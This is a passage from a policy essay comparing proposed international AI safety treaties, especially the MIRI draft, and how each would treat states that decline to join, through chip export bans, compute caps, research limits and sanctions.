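The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggested a similar bargain in *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay for Lawfare. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as controls on chip exports and access to cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology.

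### A conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a new treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit models above a certain amount of training compute during their development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

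Their recommended provisions do not address states that do not join, though in their review they judge trade and sharing AI's benefits to be the most promising incentives for joining. A conditional pause could therefore take its measures for those states from one of the other plans.

A government that doubts the danger might accept a conditional pause more readily than a fixed cap, because it can expect its developers' models to pass the audits. But each country's institute may be the only one with enough access to audit that country's models. The institute might be reluctant to stop a national champion, and other members would have to rely on its findings.

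The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their main thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and this choice affects how many states outside an agreement could exceed the limit. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so a university in almost any country could exceed the lowest threshold. Performing 10²⁵ operations in three months would take more than 3,000 such chips, and far fewer outside states could assemble that many unnoticed.

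### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal, and the harshest on states that do not join, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI. Its draft treaty has fifteen articles and is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. A conference version with the same title appeared in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

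The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its members would accept strict limits:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot.
- Within 120 days, owners must place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a facility that inspectors monitor.
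- Researchers may not work on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or on better AI chips.

The upper limit would prevent members from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Members could keep using the models they already had.

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They would also need permission from the coalition's technical body to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Factories have used that technology since about 2011, so the rule would cover the main processors in almost any recent phone or laptop, making it far broader than Belfield's ban. The article refers to chips but not to products that contain them, so governments would have to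 decide whether non-parties could still import finished phones. Non-parties could rent AI chips in member states under supervision, though Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too.

In a separate post on non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds two measures that are not in the fifteen articles. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so that firms there could not undercut members by neglecting safety. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters.

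The research limits would require members to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a state that had not joined to continue such work would risk arrest, while those who gave it up could get paid positions in safer fields. Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is practical because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

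Finally, Article XII lets members act against any state, party or not, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. No member would have to take part, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that each would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by the others.

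Some of these measures have close precedents and others have none.

| Measure | Closest precedent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on training compute | A 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | Well as a numerical cap, but it bound only two states |
| No AI chips or chip-making equipment for non-parties | The Montreal Protocol's export ban; the chemical weapons treaty's bans on trade with non-parties | Well |
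| Permission to sell non-parties other modern chips | The Western committee that controlled exports to communist countries in the Cold War | Partly: it was not a treaty, and it targeted rivals |
| Import ban on non-parties' AI services | The Montreal Protocol's import ban | Well in purpose, but that ban covered goods that customs officers could inspect |
| Shared computing for members | The NPT's support for civilian nuclear technology | Well |
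| Research limits that follow people abroad | The chemical weapons treaty, whose parties must apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad | Well for the reach abroad, but no treaty bans such a wide range of civilian research |
| Sanctions on non-parties | Security Council sanctions on North Korea | Partly: the Council imposed them, not the members of a treaty |
| Sabotage or force against non-parties | None in a treaty | Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 without treaty authority |
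| Surrender of chips by a state that withdraws | None | Scher and colleagues say that they found no real equivalent |

Under Article XII, members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate for it. That promise would not bind an attacked state that had never joined, and the UN Charter's limits on force would still apply.

Most countries would give up little AI development by joining, because they have no company that trains models near the limit. They would avoid the chip ban and gain access to computing power. But they would have to accept inspections and research limits under rules that two other states control. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Amendments adopted by the council would take effect without a vote by the other members, so a government that joined to keep its supply of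 chips could be bound by obligations it had never approved.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a version with different voting rules. It denies chips to non-parties in the same way, but gives every member one vote in a general conference. The council would have fifteen seats, including five for the permanent members of the Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority. Smaller states would have more reason to join this version, but the United States and China would have less because they would not have vetoes.

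### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What outsiders lose | What joiners gain | Who must join first | How an outsider can qualify without joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Sales of goods made with AI; possibly chips | Trade with certified countries; help with monitoring; safe AI | Any willing group, though large markets would give it more force | By getting its own rules certified |
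| Belfield | The most advanced AI chips | Those chips | The main chip-producing countries | Only by accepting the agency's safeguards, which is most of what joining involves |
| O'Keefe | Chips and cloud computing | A share of the benefits of safe AI | The United States and its allies | Probably by following the members' rules |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing specified | Less risk from other members; possibly trade and shared benefits | The United States and China | There is no penalty to escape |
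| Scher and colleagues | AI chips and chip-making equipment; free access to other modern chips; possibly sales of AI services; protection from attack if they try to build superintelligence | Supervised chips; shared computing; help with costs | The United States and China | By a special arrangement, intended for Taiwan |

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

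The MIRI draft has no general exemption for states that obey the limits without joining. Suppose a country let inspectors monitor all its large clusters and trained nothing above the limit, but refused to join a body run by the United States and China. Under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, the parties could exempt that country, but under the MIRI draft it would still face the chip ban. Adding such an exemption would make the ban easier to defend under trade law. The coalition might lose some members, but those states would still be obeying the limits.

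The MIRI draft's articles set no minimum number of ratifications for it to enter into force. If too few states joined at first, the clauses on outsiders would hurt the members, as in the trade-ban example with ten states. In practice the draft could not work without the United States and China, because it gives their inspectors and intelligence agencies most of the important jobs.

### Objections and replies

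The most obvious objection is that the two leading states may never agree. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt AI development. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. By these estimates, a deal between the two would at first gain more time than any measure aimed at a third country. The two states could start with that deal and negotiate the rules for outsiders while it held, although openly published models and research would shorten the time available.

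MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, and that governments can prepare by taking smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs, and later test ways of verifying limits. The dialogue and incident channel the two countries agreed to in September resemble the early steps. But such steps do not always lead to restraint. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for more than two decades.

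A second objection is that denying chips to countries encourages them to make their own. Belfield accepts this, and that it could also encourage smuggling and research into methods that need fewer chips, but replies that American export controls already create the same incentives. In 2024 Belfield thought an independent supply chain was years if not decades away. That is still plausible for most countries, but China has since made progress. An offer to restore access could weaken the incentive if the excluded country believed it, but a government that has watched the United States tighten, relax and again tighten its chip rules might build its own factories anyway.

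The objection matters most for a coalition of American allies. Such a coalition would be easier to form than one that included China, but China would then be the main country outside it, and China is the country best able to replace what the coalition withheld.

Secret projects are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find clusters of 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers, who might come forward even in non-party states that inspectors could not enter.

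Scher and colleagues consider their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that progress in AI could make it less effective. They said the same in the July 2026 version. Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute most of its 2026 models needed makes the timing of adoption more important.

A member could also abuse its powers, for example by describing a rival's ordinary data centre as a superintelligence project and attacking it. The draft requires an attacker to publish its reasons, keep the attack proportionate and stop once the threat is over. It also forbids annexation and regime change. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it needs consensus to act, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The version with a fifteen-member council would remove this veto, but the veto is one reason for the two countries to accept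 the treaty.

Critics also worry that governments could abuse their power at home, since they would be tracking researchers and controlling large computers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is more likely to produce tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Only someone who thinks superintelligence is possible and fairly near would find this persuasive, since anyone else would see it as accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

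People often disagree about how strict a treaty should be because they disagree about whether developers can recognise a dangerous model in time. If audits can find the danger during training, a conditional pause could prevent harm without giving up the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so the limit has to come well before they do. They acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, impose costs on industry and end the American lead, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. A government that puts the chance far lower would have good reason to refuse to join, and the coalition would then treat it as an outsider.

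### Where governments stand in December 2026

In September, 22 leaders called on UN members to explore a new AI institution. Their call is the official text closest to these proposals, but none of the functions it lists for the institution would determine what happens to a state that declines to take part.

The United States and China have a dialogue but have not agreed on any limit, and the United States has kept tightening its chip controls. Chinese official statements have become more open about the danger. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could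 threaten human survival.

China has objected to the methods that most of these proposals rely on. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and condemns unilateral coercion that disrupts the supply chain. China might be more receptive to a coalition that it helped to lead. It denounced the NPT as discriminatory for years, but joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power and now cites the treaty to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

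In the United States, much of the pressure for restraint has come from AI companies and their staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, left open how an international effort would work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

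A law of this kind would raise the problem of outsiders even without a treaty. The best Chinese open-weight model was about two months behind its American rivals when it came out in November. If only American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days, the delay could use up much of their lead, unless other countries adopted a similar rule or chip controls slowed those countries by as much.

Two official texts already deal with outsiders. The European Union's AI Act bars non-compliant AI systems from its market wherever their developers are. Scholefield and colleagues compare this rule to the trade rules that Trager and colleagues propose. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights instead encourages its parties to help other states follow its terms and join. Neither text limits how powerful a model may be or sets out what would happen to a state that refused to limit frontier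 AI.
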